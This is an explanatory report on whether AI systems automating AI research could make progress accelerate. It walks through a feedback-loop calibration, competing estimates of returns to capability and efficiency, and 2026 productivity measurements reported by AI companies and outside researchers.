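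Multiplying the three shows how large an improvement is after one trip around the loop, relative to its original size. Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and that effort finds better algorithms. If the product is above one, each trip produces a larger improvement than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5 by comparing models' scores with their training compute. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index would have to make researchers about 15% more productive.

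The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of about four over 16 points. Meeting the condition would have required a factor of about nine.

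Cunningham and colleagues describe this calibration as very rough, and several of its inputs could change the answer:

- **The fourfold gain is self-reported**, and they think it is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point.
- **The value of *r* may be too low.** If software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, while research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The observed 9% would then exceed it.
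- **It may also be too high.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.
- **The gain per point is probably rising.** GPT-5 helped researchers far more compared with GPT-4 than GPT-2 did compared with GPT-1.

The calculation also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which the experiments with small models contradict. It treats capability as a single number, but AI might become very good at the parts of research where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without improving elsewhere. If two processes each account for half the cost of a training run and AI makes one almost free, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such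 cases to produce temporary growth spurts.

Their paper also gives a way to estimate *e* from spending. It multiplies the exponent for the value of a better model, between 0.15 and 0.3, by the share of a company's research budget that goes to running AI. Even with the highest exponent, *e* can reach 0.15 only if that share is at least half. No public data exist on the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

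*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, puts the odds of sustained acceleration closer to even. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed one for AI progress to keep accelerating. He based the first estimate on how quickly METR's time horizons have grown and the second on published estimates of software progress. When he sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress: acceleration continued in none of the cases where that rate was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

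The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. It also assumes that more research effort never stops being useful, an assumption Trammell objects to. All of these calculations measure the total amount of AI labor, so they don't distinguish an AI model that thinks faster from more copies of the same model.

### What AI companies and others measured in 2026

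The largest reported gains are in how much code programmers write. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the lines of code that each of the company's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the productivity gain the engineers themselves reported, and AI can easily lengthen a program without improving it.

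Research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work behind each release. Because 180% is a maximum, coding's true share may be higher.

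Outsiders can also examine OpenAI's Codex, a coding program whose source code is public. Epoch AI found that Codex contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This measure doesn't rely on self-reported productivity, and it is better evidence than a count of lines because it tracks demanding work. However, it covers only one project and measures programming rather than discoveries.

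Most of the figures on research itself come from the AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings can both be true if the work Claude leads was not limiting the company's progress, or if people now spend their time checking Claude's work.

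Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. This is again a company's test of its own product. Choosing well could save more time than coding fast, because each bad experiment uses scarce compute.

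OpenAI announced in its September 2026 post "Research acceleration" that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim again rests on OpenAI's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, newer models improved on benchmarks but not at the company's actual research.

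*When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise found that AI companies already use AI to speed up their research. Experts disagree about how much difference it will make. The measurements so far can't settle that disagreement, and they are even less informative about the effect of thinking speed, because newer models are also more capable and companies run more copies of them. A company could isolate the effect of speed by giving some research teams a model running at 750 tokens per second and others the same model at 54.
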